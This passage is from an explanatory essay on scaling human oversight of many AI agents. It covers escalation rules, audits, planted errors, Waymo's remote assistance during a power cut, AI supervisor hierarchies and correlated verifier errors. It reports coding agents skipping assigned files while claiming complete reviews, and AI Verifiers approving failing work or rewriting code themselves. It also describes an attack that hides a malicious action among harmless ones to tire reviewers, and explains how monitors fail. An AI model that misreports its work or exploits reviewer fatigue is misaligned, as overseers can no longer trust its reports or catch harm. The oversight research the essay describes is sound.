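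Trading pauses suggest two further precautions. During a pause, software could hold back agents' actions but let the agents keep reading and revising their plans, as traders can revise their orders. It could also hide exactly what triggers a pause, because an agent that knows when approvals will stop might rush to send its requests first. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the triggers for automatic limits on shared resources so that agents can't game them.

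Neither study measured human workload, so we can infer little about it from the comparison. Many traders can respond during a pause in trading, and they have money at stake. A pause among agents may leave one overseer with the same queue, so it helps only if she can use the time to clear it.

### Will organisations keep to the limits?

Organisations deploy agents largely because they are fast, so a limit that makes agents wait reduces that benefit. Managers will be tempted to raise the limit whenever a deadline approaches. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that stopping for human review reduces speed and scale, and that fully automated arrangements may outcompete those that keep people involved. Some past limits did not hold, including the FAA's after the 1981 strike. Naito notes that the US patent office limited claims per application in 2007 but rescinded the limit in 2009 after a court challenge.

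However, if a person must review every change, agents that work faster than the reviewer lengthen the queue without getting more work finished. Naito adds that an overloaded system rations review anyway, through delays and weaker checks, so the choice is whether to ration it openly. This argument is convincing where review is compulsory, but where it is optional, a manager can speed up work by dropping it and may not see the harm until a serious error gets through.

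Changing what organisations reward could reduce the temptation. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers mostly judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight separately. They favour adding deliberate friction at important moments and removing output targets that discourage scrutiny. An organisation could also raise a limit only while overseers keep finding planted errors. Managers should not make that decision alone, because after the strike managers were far less likely than controllers to think that controllers had too much traffic.

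Competition between organisations is harder to deal with, because a company that slows its agents may lose business to one that doesn't. US trading pauses avoid this problem by stopping trade in a stock on every exchange at once. Reid and colleagues similarly conclude that when agents from different organisations draw on a shared resource, voluntary restraint fails because other agents take whatever the restrained ones leave, so the organisations need enforced common limits. Existing law offers little help with review capacity. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Naito observes that such rules don't specify how reviewers can keep pace with a rapidly growing volume of work.

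## Which events should reach a person, and what if many arrive at once?

An overseer can shorten her queue by limiting agents' activity, which slows them down, or by deciding fewer things herself. Under management by exception, agents carry out routine, reversible actions under a standing policy, and a person decides only on actions that are costly, irreversible or new. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats an arrangement like this as unavoidable, because nobody can approve every action when agents take long series of them.

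### A sorting rule

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by type. Agents may read low-risk data freely, as long as software logs the access. Medium-risk actions must pass automatic checks. Payments, deletions, deployments, permission changes and messages to outsiders need fresh approval from the person responsible.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that software can apply to each action separately:

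escalate if p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B

Here *p* is the estimated chance that the action succeeds, τ is the lowest acceptable chance, and *B* is the most an agent may spend without asking. Suppose the online shop's developer sets τ at 90 per cent and *B* at £50.

| Action | Chance of success | Can someone undo it? | Cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read last week's orders | 99% | Nothing to undo | £0 | Agent |
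| Reword a product description | 95% | Yes | £0 | Agent |
| Rent a server, with free cancellation | 95% | Yes | £300 | Person, because of the cost |
| Refund a customer £20 | 98% | No | £20 | Person, because it is irreversible |
| Repair an unfamiliar fault in a test copy of the tax code | 60% | Yes | £0 | Person, because it may well fail |

The refund shows that the rule is too broad. A mistake would lose the shop £20, but if the shop makes 200 refunds a day and each approval takes 4 minutes, the approvals take more than 13 hours a day. The developer could exempt refunds of up to £50 that go back to the card the customer paid with. She would also need to cap the daily total, or a faulty agent could issue thousands of small refunds, each within the £50 limit.

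The estimated chance of success is the least reliable part of the rule, because it often comes from the agent's own model. Reid and colleagues note that language models frequently misstate their confidence, so an agent that has misunderstood the tax fault might report a 95 per cent chance of success and go ahead. Software can partly make up for this by checking the logs and, if no agent has taken that kind of action before, sending it to a person however confident the agent is.

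### False alarms and missed events

Any sorting rule stops some harmless actions and lets some dangerous ones through. Dangerous actions are usually rare, so even a low rate of false alarms can fill the queue. Suppose 100 agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. The table compares three illustrative settings of the rule, with 4 minutes of review per escalation:

| Setting | Dangerous actions stopped | Safe actions stopped | Escalations a day | Share that are dangerous | Review time | Dangerous actions missed |
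|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 70% | 1% | 169 | 41% | 11 hours | 30 |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 585 | 15% | 39 hours | 10 |
| Strict | 99% | 20% | 2,079 | 5% | 139 hours | 1 |

The medium setting stops one safe action in 20, but because safe actions outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, 85 per cent of the escalations are false alarms. Moving to the strict setting stops nine more dangerous actions and adds about 100 hours of review, or about 11 hours per extra dangerous action stopped. That could be worthwhile if one of the nine would have destroyed the customer database, but not if they were all mistaken £20 refunds. The table's figures are also correct only if reviewers recognise every dangerous action they see, which approval fatigue makes unlikely at 2,000 escalations a day.

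Turan measured this trade-off for software that scored the 125 coding actions with simple rules and a small Claude model. The software could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too. Everyday work should be easier to sort, because Turan chose mostly hard cases, and two-thirds of them needed approval or blocking.

It can also be unclear what counts as dangerous. When Turan had a language model label the actions in three reviewer roles, it labelled 87 of them safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and only 45 as the "cautious" one. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that, but an organisation has to decide which actions are dangerous before it can count how many its rule misses.

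### Measuring what gets through

An overseer sees every false alarm from the sorting rule but not the events it misses, because those never enter her queue. To find them, an organisation has to check actions that went ahead without review. Random audits do this without relying on the same rule to identify which actions are risky.

Small audits can be falsely reassuring. In the medium setting, 9,415 actions a day go ahead, including the 10 dangerous ones. A random sample of 200 has an 81 per cent chance of containing none of the 10. If all 200 are safe, the true share of dangerous actions could still plausibly be as high as 3/200, or 1.5 per cent, which is about 140 a day. Two weeks of daily audits have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dangerous action. Sampling risky kinds of action more heavily would find more in the same time.

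An audit's precision depends mainly on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of actions the sample is drawn from. The developer can therefore keep checking 200 actions a day as she goes from 100 agents to 1,000, and still know the miss rate about as precisely. Auditing is one of the few parts of oversight whose total workload can stay fixed. However, with ten times as many actions, the same miss rate means ten times as many missed events.

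Planted errors give faster results because the organisation knows where they are. Errors planted before the sorting rule test both the rule and the reviewers, whereas those planted among the items awaiting approval test only the reviewers. If the developer plants 50 dangerous actions and the rule stops 45, the rule catches 90 per cent. If the reviewers then reject 36 of those 45, they catch 80 per cent of what they see, and the combined catch rate is 72 per cent. With only 50 trials, the true combined rate could easily be anywhere from 58 to 83 per cent.

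Software has to cancel any planted action that reviewers miss, or the test will do real damage. Planted errors also cover only the kinds of failure someone has thought of. Random audits can find others, so an organisation needs both.

### When sorting limits the total

Sorting reduces total human effort but doesn't necessarily bound it. In the workload model, *n* agents that each escalate *r* times an hour, at *t* minutes a time, stay within a limit of *H* minutes an hour only if

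r ≤ H/(t·n)

When human review time is limited, ten times as many agents means each can escalate only a tenth as often. With a limit of 200 minutes of review time an hour and 4 minutes per escalation, 100 agents can each escalate once every 2 hours, 1,000 agents once every 20 hours, and 10,000 agents once every 200 hours.

That rate stays the same when a fixed rule is applied to the same kind of work, but it falls if people turn their decisions into policy. Once the developer has decided how to treat an unfamiliar tax fault, all her agents can follow the decision, and the benefit grows with the number of agents. The Singapore Consensus also recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents show they are reliable.

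But irreversible actions remain irreversible regardless of experience. If one in five of the escalations in the opening example must always go to a person, those alone would take 400 minutes of human time an hour with 1,000 agents. To stay within the limit, the developer would have to give agents fewer irreversible tasks, approve such actions in groups, or let agents take some of them under a policy and accept the occasional loss.

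### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses management by exception on a large scale. Its cars drive themselves and request human help when their software is uncertain, though they are not language-model agents. Waymo explained the process in a February 2026 letter, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published with letters from other companies.

When a self-driving car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and software assigns it to an available human assistant with the right training. The assistant might confirm that the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car can accept or reject the advice, and the assistant moves on to a request from any other car. Answers take seconds on average, and cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an answer arrives. A specialised team handles collisions and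 other serious events.

Waymo's assistants don't watch the cars between requests, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. The ratio on the road is lower because not every car is out at once. The fleet provides more than 400,000 rides a week. If 70 assistants are always on duty, each ride takes less than two minutes of their time on average, including time spent waiting for requests.

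Waymo's letter adds that requests per mile have fallen considerably, but it gives no figures. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he asked refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the rate is falling fast enough to keep total effort level as the fleet grows.

A person who is handed a decision may still get it wrong. The senator's report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. Waymo and Tesla both review samples of their assistants' work, which can uncover such errors. These reviews don't cover cases where a car should have asked for help and didn't.

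### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power failure put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the state regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed down, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

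Over the 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. Some had other causes, such as congestion. In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. Most crossings went well, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation caused the trouble.

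Some of the resulting work fell on people outside Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, with one call lasting 53 minutes, mostly on hold, and that a stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city identified 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, because cars already on the streets still had to park or return to a depot. Refusing new work can therefore be too slow a response once a burst has begun.

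Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's explanation fits that view. The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts, but it had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

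A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard to do when assistants treat each car's request as a separate problem. A burst of escalations can therefore also create conflicts between requests.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose each of 100 agents has a 5 per cent chance of escalating in any ten-minute window, so that five escalate on average. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation (how far the number typically strays from its average) is √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2. Under the same assumption, more than 12 agents escalate in fewer than one window in 500.

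If agents tend to escalate at the same time, the standard deviation becomes

√(n·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)·ρ])

where *n* is the number of agents and *p* is now each agent's chance of escalating. The correlation between any two agents, ρ, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always escalate together. With ρ at just 0.1, the standard deviation rises to 7.2. The average is still five, so a manager who looks only at averages would notice no difference.

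Several patterns of work could produce these figures. For example, each agent could have a 4 per cent chance of escalating in 49 out of 50 windows, and a 53 per cent chance in the remaining one because of a shared failure. If each escalation takes 4 minutes, three overseers are busy about half the time in a normal window. In the window with the shared failure, about 53 escalations take about 212 minutes of work. The overseers need more than two hours to clear that backlog while ordinary requests keep arriving, and this happens about once every eight hours.

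Adding agents evens out the workload when escalations are independent, but hardly at all when they are correlated. With 1,000 agents, the average is 50 escalations. If they are independent, the standard deviation is 6.9, or 14 per cent of the average, down from 44 per cent with 100 agents. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 69, or 138 per cent of the average, compared with 144 per cent with 100 agents. A large organisation that relies on its size to smooth out the work could therefore be badly understaffed for a burst.

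Copies of one model are especially likely to escalate together. They have the same training and often the same instructions and tools, so a situation that confuses one will probably confuse the others. Carlini's 16 agents all ran into the same bug, and Waymo's cars all followed the same confirmation rule. Copies can also all make the same mistake without noticing it. None of them escalates then, so the queue stays short, and only an audit or a planted error is likely to reveal the problem.

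Someone could also cause a burst deliberately. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones to tire the reviewer. When the software escalated 88 per cent of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time with 50 harmless actions. When the software escalated 26 per cent, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100. Escalating fewer actions protects the reviewer's attention but lets more of the dangerous actions skip review.

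### Preparing for a burst

An agent needs a safe action to take while it waits for a person, and that action may become unsafe when hundreds of agents take it at once. Stopping can protect the passengers of one robotaxi that needs help, but many stopped cars can block a city's ambulances. During the power cut, Waymo eventually directed its fleet to pull over and park. A software agent can similarly release its claims on shared resources and leave unfinished changes in staging.

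*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends suspending only the work that depends on the pending decision. Once a person has decided, the software should check the remaining steps against current conditions before running them. For example, while a refund is awaiting approval, the agent can keep working on the receipts page, but before issuing the refund it must check that nobody else has already paid the customer.

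Grouping identical requests reduces the total work. Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there the context to send fewer requests. In the example with 53 escalations, suppose 45 come from one expired password. At four minutes per request, handling all 53 separately takes 212 minutes. If replacing the password takes ten minutes, grouping those 45 cuts the total to 42 minutes. A wrong answer would then reach all 45 agents, so an overseer should try the shared answer on a few of them first.

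Reserve staff can handle what remains, but they are expensive if they do nothing else. Answering all 53 requests separately within ten minutes would take more than 20 overseers, most of them idle for the rest of the day. Companies can instead call on people with other jobs. Waymo has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists available to support them. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, brings in more, transfers requests to another centre or makes fewer cars available.

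Urgent requests also need their own staff. Waymo acknowledged at a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge had delayed its answers to hotline calls as well as to cars, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo has since introduced a system for prioritising problems. Since July 2026, state rules have required companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When a car gets stranded, companies must also report whether others of the same make were stranded at the same time, which should make correlated failures easier to count.

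Staggered updates limit bursts that come from the agents' own software. If a developer gives a new version to five of her 100 agents and waits a day, a fault in it can produce five escalations instead of 100. Staggering doesn't limit bursts from outside causes, such as a power cut.

Using a mix of models helps only modestly. If half of the 100 agents ran a second model whose escalations were unrelated to the first's, the standard deviation would fall from 7.2 to 5.3. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because the same expired passwords and power cuts would affect both models, and overseers would have to learn how both models behave. Variety may help more with blind spots, since one model may report a problem that the other misses.

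Preparing for one shared cause may not help with the next. In November 2026, several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it stopped rides across the Bay Area before the next storms arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Pausing early keeps cars from getting stranded together, but it works only when someone can foresee the cause, and passengers lose their rides even if the storm turns out to be mild.

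## Can AI supervisors stand between the agents and the people?

Even a good sorting rule sends people a separate request for every decision it doesn't leave to an agent. An organisation can reduce the number of these requests by putting AI supervisors between its agents and its staff. The supervisors assign work, check it and answer routine questions, and staff deal only with what the supervisors can't resolve.

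### How the hierarchy works

A lead agent divides a job among the agents below it. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) describes the lead's plan as a graph that shows which tasks depend on which and changes as the work proceeds. Checking agents compare finished work with the requirements and either accept it or send it back. The lead then summarises the results for a supervisor above it, which in turn summarises the results from several leads. An agent that needs a decision asks its lead first, and the question moves up a level only if the lead can't answer it.

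If each AI supervisor has ten subordinates, 1,000 agents need 111 supervisors on three levels: 100 on the first, ten on the second and one at the top. The person in charge deals only with the top supervisor. Ten thousand agents would need 1,111 supervisors on four levels, but the person in charge would still deal with only one.

That contact could still send her too many requests. At the opening example's rate, 1,000 agents escalate 500 requests an hour, which would take 2,000 minutes of human time. If three levels of supervisors each resolve 80 per cent of the requests they receive, four an hour reach her and take 16 minutes. With 10,000 agents and four levels, eight an hour reach her. If each level resolves 90 per cent, she gets one request every two hours in both cases, because the fourth level offsets the tenfold increase in agents.

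Total human effort stays bounded only if each AI supervisor passes up no more requests than a single subordinate sends it. Decisions reserved for people break this condition because supervisors must pass all of them up.

The assumption of ten subordinates per supervisor comes from rough estimates for people. In one test in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, teams with a lead that ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five agents. If each supervisor had five subordinates, 1,000 agents would need 251 supervisors on five levels. But Anthropic's 1,000-agent proof used one lead for 999 helpers, and software checked every result.

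Current models seem to work better in a clear hierarchy. Anthropic reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a well-defined request and result, but have trouble when they are long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. A lead agent can also group identical requests before they reach a person.

The drawback of AI supervisors is that a mistake near the top spreads to all the agents below. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted a small error in the instructions of the agent that first received a team's work. In teams that passed work along a chain, the error spread from one agent to the next. Agents that encountered the error repeatedly were more likely to adopt it.

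### What each summary leaves out

Suppose the refund agent in the online shop skips a test because the test server is down. That test was the only one that covered prices stored in pence.

| Written by | Report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Full log of 300 actions | Nothing, but nobody has time to read it |
| First-level supervisor | "Refunds finished, 41 of 42 tests passed, one skipped" | What the skipped test covered |
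| Second-level supervisor | "Payments finished and tested" | That the agent skipped a test |
| Top supervisor | "The shop is on schedule for Friday" | Anything about payments |

The developer doesn't learn that refunds may be a hundred times too large, even though no supervisor has lied. Foster suggests that a summary for an overseer should cover an agent's goals, current state, recent actions and pending decisions. This example shows that the summary should also list what the agent didn't check.

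Agents often don't report what they skipped. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which, in 68 per cent of runs, coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review. In 80 per cent of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The paper recommends that an agent report what it checked and where, separately from how confident it is.

Summaries can also reverse a decision. Suppose nine agents in three groups vote on whether a change is safe. Two groups vote 2–1 in favour and the third votes 3–0 against. If each group's lead reports only the majority view, the change wins by two groups to one, although five of the nine agents opposed it. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) shows that reporting the vote counts preserves the overall majority while still sending the top supervisor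 fewer messages.

Several reports that agree may all rest on one source. Three leads might confirm a supplier's price because their agents all read the same outdated page. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof that a supervisor who sees only the reports can't tell such agreement from independent confirmation. Reports therefore need to name their sources.

To check the summaries, the developer needs the full logs and a link from each claim to its evidence. Agents also need a way to reach her without going through their supervisors. She can then audit agents at random, tracing each one's work from the log to the top summary. If she traces five agents' work a day, at half an hour each, and one trace in ten contains a serious omission, she has about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one in a five-day week.

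### Three checks with the same blind spot

Several checks in a row can let far fewer failures through than one, provided they miss different failures. If three checks each independently miss 10 per cent of failures, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, get through all three.

Now suppose 5 per cent of failures are invisible to all the checks. Each check still misses 10 per cent overall, so it misses about 5.3 per cent of the visible failures.

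| Checks | Failures that get through if checks are independent | Failures that get through with a shared 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

Of 1,000 failures, an organisation with three checks would expect one to get past all three, but about 50 would. Testing each check separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because each one misses 10 per cent either way.

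Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, proves that however many checks are used, the share of failures that get through cannot fall below the share that none of the checks can detect. Extra checks also help less than expected when failures are merely hard to detect, because those that pass one check tend to pass the next. In one of Han's examples, half of all answers are wrong and each check catches 70 per cent of the wrong ones on average. If the checks were independent, about 0.24 per cent of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between the checks' verdicts on wrong answers, the figure is 4.7 per cent, about 20 times as high.

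Each check also rejects some good work. If three checks each wrongly reject 5 per cent of it, together they reject about 14 per cent, and agents must redo that work or ask a person to overrule the check. Adding checks can therefore increase people's workload without catching the failures that matter most.

### How much models' mistakes overlap

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the overlap by having pairs of models judge the same claims. If each model accepts a share *p* of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both accept is

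p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

If two independent models each accept 10 per cent of false claims, both would accept the same false claim 1 per cent of the time. In one set of tests, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Those correlations would raise the share of false claims that both models accept to 4.2 and 3.3 per cent, respectively.

In practice, mixing families helped even less. In that set of tests, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims, compared with 8.9 per cent for two models from different families. In another set, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family. In the worst case, 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

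Larger panels have the same problem. Han cites a finding, also cited by Gorbett and colleagues, that nine leading models acting as judges supplied only about two independent votes' worth of information. Better models may not solve this, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as their abilities grew. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar mistakes among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Both studies predate the current models, so the mistakes of today's supervisors could overlap more or less than these studies found.

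Han recommends using a different kind of check rather than adding more of the same kind. Three models reading the refund code might all miss the switch from pounds to pence, but a test refund would expose it.

Shared mistakes are especially awkward for a hierarchy that sends up only unresolved matters, because agents that make the same mistake agree with each other. In Krishnamaneni's model, nine agents vote, and each is normally wrong 20 per cent of the time. In a tenth of cases, a shared fault such as bad data makes each agent wrong much more often. A more reliable verifier can check only some of the votes:

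| Which votes the verifier checks | Wrong decisions if the fault makes agents wrong 80% of the time | Wrong decisions if it makes them wrong 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Close votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Random votes | 9.06% | 9.41% |

Checking close votes works better in the first case but worse in the second, where the agents are often nearly unanimous and wrong. Checking the votes where a check is expected to prevent the most errors cuts the share of wrong decisions in the second case to 6.73 per cent. A supervisor should therefore refer some decisions to people even when all the agents agree.

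### How often AI checkers accept failing work

A miss rate of 10 per cent may be optimistic. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of three agents on tasks such as fixing security flaws and repairing faulty data. The Planner reads the full requirements but can't edit anything. The Executor writes and runs the code but sees only a short brief and the other agents' messages. The Verifier reads the requirements and the Executor's results, then passes or fails the work. Each agent has an isolated workspace with permissions that enforce these limits. A script grades the final result, which shows when the Verifier is wrong.

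Thirteen models attempted 90 tasks, both alone and in teams. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 35.6 per cent of tasks alone and 37.8 per cent in a team. Several weaker models gained more than ten percentage points in teams, while some others did worse.

In separate runs that combined three smaller models in different roles, Verifiers approved 49.4 per cent of the work that had failed the script's check. The rate ranged from 36 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures exclude the many runs in which the Verifier gave no verdict, and counting those as refusals lowers the overall rate to 22.3 per cent. Verifiers rejected passing work less often, at a rate below 19 per cent for each model.

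Some Verifiers approved work without looking at the evidence, some repeated the Executor's claim that it had finished, and some rewrote the code themselves. In a test of 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, teams scored 5.5 points higher on average without a Verifier. Kim and colleagues suggest that Verifiers sometimes redirected or overwrote work that would otherwise have passed.

Verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times when only instructions defined the agents' roles, compared with 72 times when permissions enforced them. The share of tasks passed was about the same, at 42.7 per cent with instructions alone and 40.5 per cent with enforced permissions, so an organisation that looked only at results wouldn't notice that a Verifier was checking its own edits.

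Current AI supervisors may do much better than these small models, but replacing AI supervisors with people wouldn't necessarily help. Kim and colleagues also ran 11 sessions in which people filled all three roles. The human verifiers approved every submission, but the work met an average of only 60 per cent of the checks the researchers could rerun. In 17 sessions that paired one person with two agents, the person approved the work 16 times, and half of the sessions took three minutes or less.

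### Does a lead agent stop errors from spreading?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compares a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents work separately, and software joins their results without checking them. In a central team, a lead assigns the work and checks what comes back. In the third kind, agents debate as equals. In the fourth, they have a lead but can also message each other. The researchers tested 260 configurations, using models from three companies on six benchmarks, and gave each design a similar amount of computing.

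| | Single agent | Independent team | Team with a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 27.7 |
| Error amplification in the agents' logs | 1 | 17.2 | 4.4 |
| Rate of omitting earlier information | 16–25% | 24.1% | 8.3% |
| Rate of self-contradiction | 12–19% | 16.8% | 9.1% |

The amplification figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, so the 17-fold figure for independent teams does not mean they produced 17 times as many wrong results. Independent teams left about 18 per cent more tasks unsolved than a single agent did, while teams with a lead left about as many unsolved as a single agent. The figures also didn't reliably predict success once the researchers accounted for other differences between the teams.

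A lead therefore seems to prevent much of the harm from dividing work, though a team with a lead takes nearly four times as many turns as a single agent and solves no more tasks on average. Teams with a lead did 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions, but 50 per cent worse on a planning task where each step depended on the last. The teams had at most nine agents, so the results don't show what happens to errors that pass through three levels of supervisors.

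A newer result is more favourable to organised checking. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 very hard mathematical problems. Independent agents solved 35 per cent and a team of four solved 57 per cent. A system that explored alternative approaches in phases, and had a team check each promising answer, solved 78 per cent. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of checking from that of exploring more ideas.

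### Who supervises the supervisors?

The main argument for AI supervision is that nothing else can grow as fast as the number of agents. Answering 500 escalations an hour would take more than 33 people working without a break. Gorbett and colleagues say AI checkers are appealing because models are cheap, fast and plentiful, while human reviewers are not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends AI-assisted oversight, among other methods.

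Supporters of AI supervisors can also argue that human oversight is a poor standard. Mitchell and colleagues stress that having a human overseer doesn't make oversight reliable, and in the Anthropic test described earlier, an automatic classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

Critics reply that AI supervisors need oversight too. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying agents' claims, argues that having one language model judge another always leads to a regress. If an agent's work needs checking because language models make mistakes, the judge's verdict needs checking for the same reason, and so does any second judge's. Foster adds that nobody has settled how a less capable supervisor, human or machine, can oversee a more capable system. The objection is strongest at the top of the hierarchy, where one supervisor decides what the developer hears about 1,000 agents.

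Because of the regress, one model's approval can't be the final reason to trust another's work, but it can still be useful because the chain can end in something other than a model's opinion. A test can show that a refund is correct, and permissions can stop an agent from issuing a larger one. People can also measure how well the supervisors work by planting errors in the lowest agents' work and counting how many get past every level. Planting and tracing 50 errors takes about the same human time with 111 supervisors as with 1,111.

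Planted errors and random audits may not warn of a rare disaster. For actions that could cause one, firm limits on what agents can do offer better protection than another layer of supervisors with the same blind spots.

An organisation also has to plan for supervisors failing. If all 111 fail at once, a person who normally gets one request every two hours could face 500 an hour, with little recent practice in deciding them. Agents that lose contact with their supervisors should therefore finish or undo their current step and pause, instead of sending every question to that person.

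## Where does the comparison with air traffic break down?

Sectors, standing rules and entry limits work in aviation partly because an aircraft is in one place at a time, moves within known physical limits, normally follows a plan that controllers have seen, and has a pilot who wants to land safely. None of this is fully true of AI agents, so each method that organisations borrow from air traffic management gives less protection than it does in aviation.

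### No agreed measure of distance

Controllers can measure the distance between two aircraft in miles and feet. If aircraft A is within 5 miles of B, and B is within 5 miles of C, then A is within 10 miles of C. Aircraft that might conflict are therefore usually in the same area, and one sector can contain most of them. Distance also changes gradually. Two aircraft that are 100 nautical miles apart and closing at 1,100 knots take about five minutes to come within 5 miles of each other, which gives a controller time to act.

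Agents have no equivalent of the distance between aircraft. In the online shop, an agent that writes product descriptions doesn't affect the refund agent until it changes the shared currency setting. That change immediately affects every agent that reads a price, so there is no gradual approach for anyone to notice. The best substitute for distance is a map of dependencies like the one Co-Coder draws, but mapping the links between files can miss other kinds of dependence. For example, in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the agents that left a faulty trial copy never changed the same object.

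Groups of agents are therefore less dependable than sectors, and no radar screen shows when someone has drawn their boundaries in the wrong place.

### Influence through meaning

Aircraft interfere with each other by being in the same place, but agents can also interfere through what they write. Reid and colleagues point out that two organisations may use the same label, such as "deadline" or "authorised", for different things. Suppose a supplier's agent records the date goods leave the warehouse, and the shop's agent reads it as the arrival date. The customer gets the wrong delivery date, and a format check won't find the error because both agents follow the agreed format. Interfaces and standard declarations therefore protect less than altitude rules do.

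Pilots reduce misunderstandings by reading clearances back to the controller. Reid and colleagues suggest a rough equivalent, in which software logs each message an agent receives and how the agent interpreted it.

Gradual drift is harder to catch than an error like the AI Village's invented contact list, which began with one false statement. Agents that share files and conventions can move away from the facts together while each reasons correctly from what it has been told, so a reviewer has no single wrong step to find. Reid and colleagues recommend separating verified files from those that agents merely generated, and regularly checking shared facts against an outside source. Both measures add work that a controller with a radar screen doesn't have to do.

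### Plans and methods that change during the work

Controllers know a flight's route, altitude and timing from its flight plan before it reaches their sector, and they know from the aircraft type how fast it can climb. The FAA can therefore forecast traffic an hour or more ahead. Agents, by contrast, choose their steps as they work, and the same agent may do the same task differently next time. Reid and colleagues add that agents can start using new tools or follow references from other agents while running, which takes them beyond what anyone approved.

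This makes it hard to schedule agents around the time available for review. Suppose the developer admits ten tasks because each should need 12 minutes of review, for a total of 120 minutes. If two of them turn into database redesigns that need 90 minutes each, the total rises to 276 minutes. The limit on unfinished work described earlier handles such overruns better than a schedule does.

Asking agents to file plans helps only partly, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it does next. Risk assessors face a similar problem because they traditionally list everything a system will do before approving it, which is impossible for a general-purpose agent. According to Reid and colleagues, many such agents never get past the experimental stage for this reason. They suggest that organisations could approve each plan instead of the agent, or treat the agent like an apprentice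 and gather evidence over time. Approving each plan adds escalations. An apprenticeship avoids most of them, but evidence about one model may not hold for the version that replaces it.

### Agents that multiply

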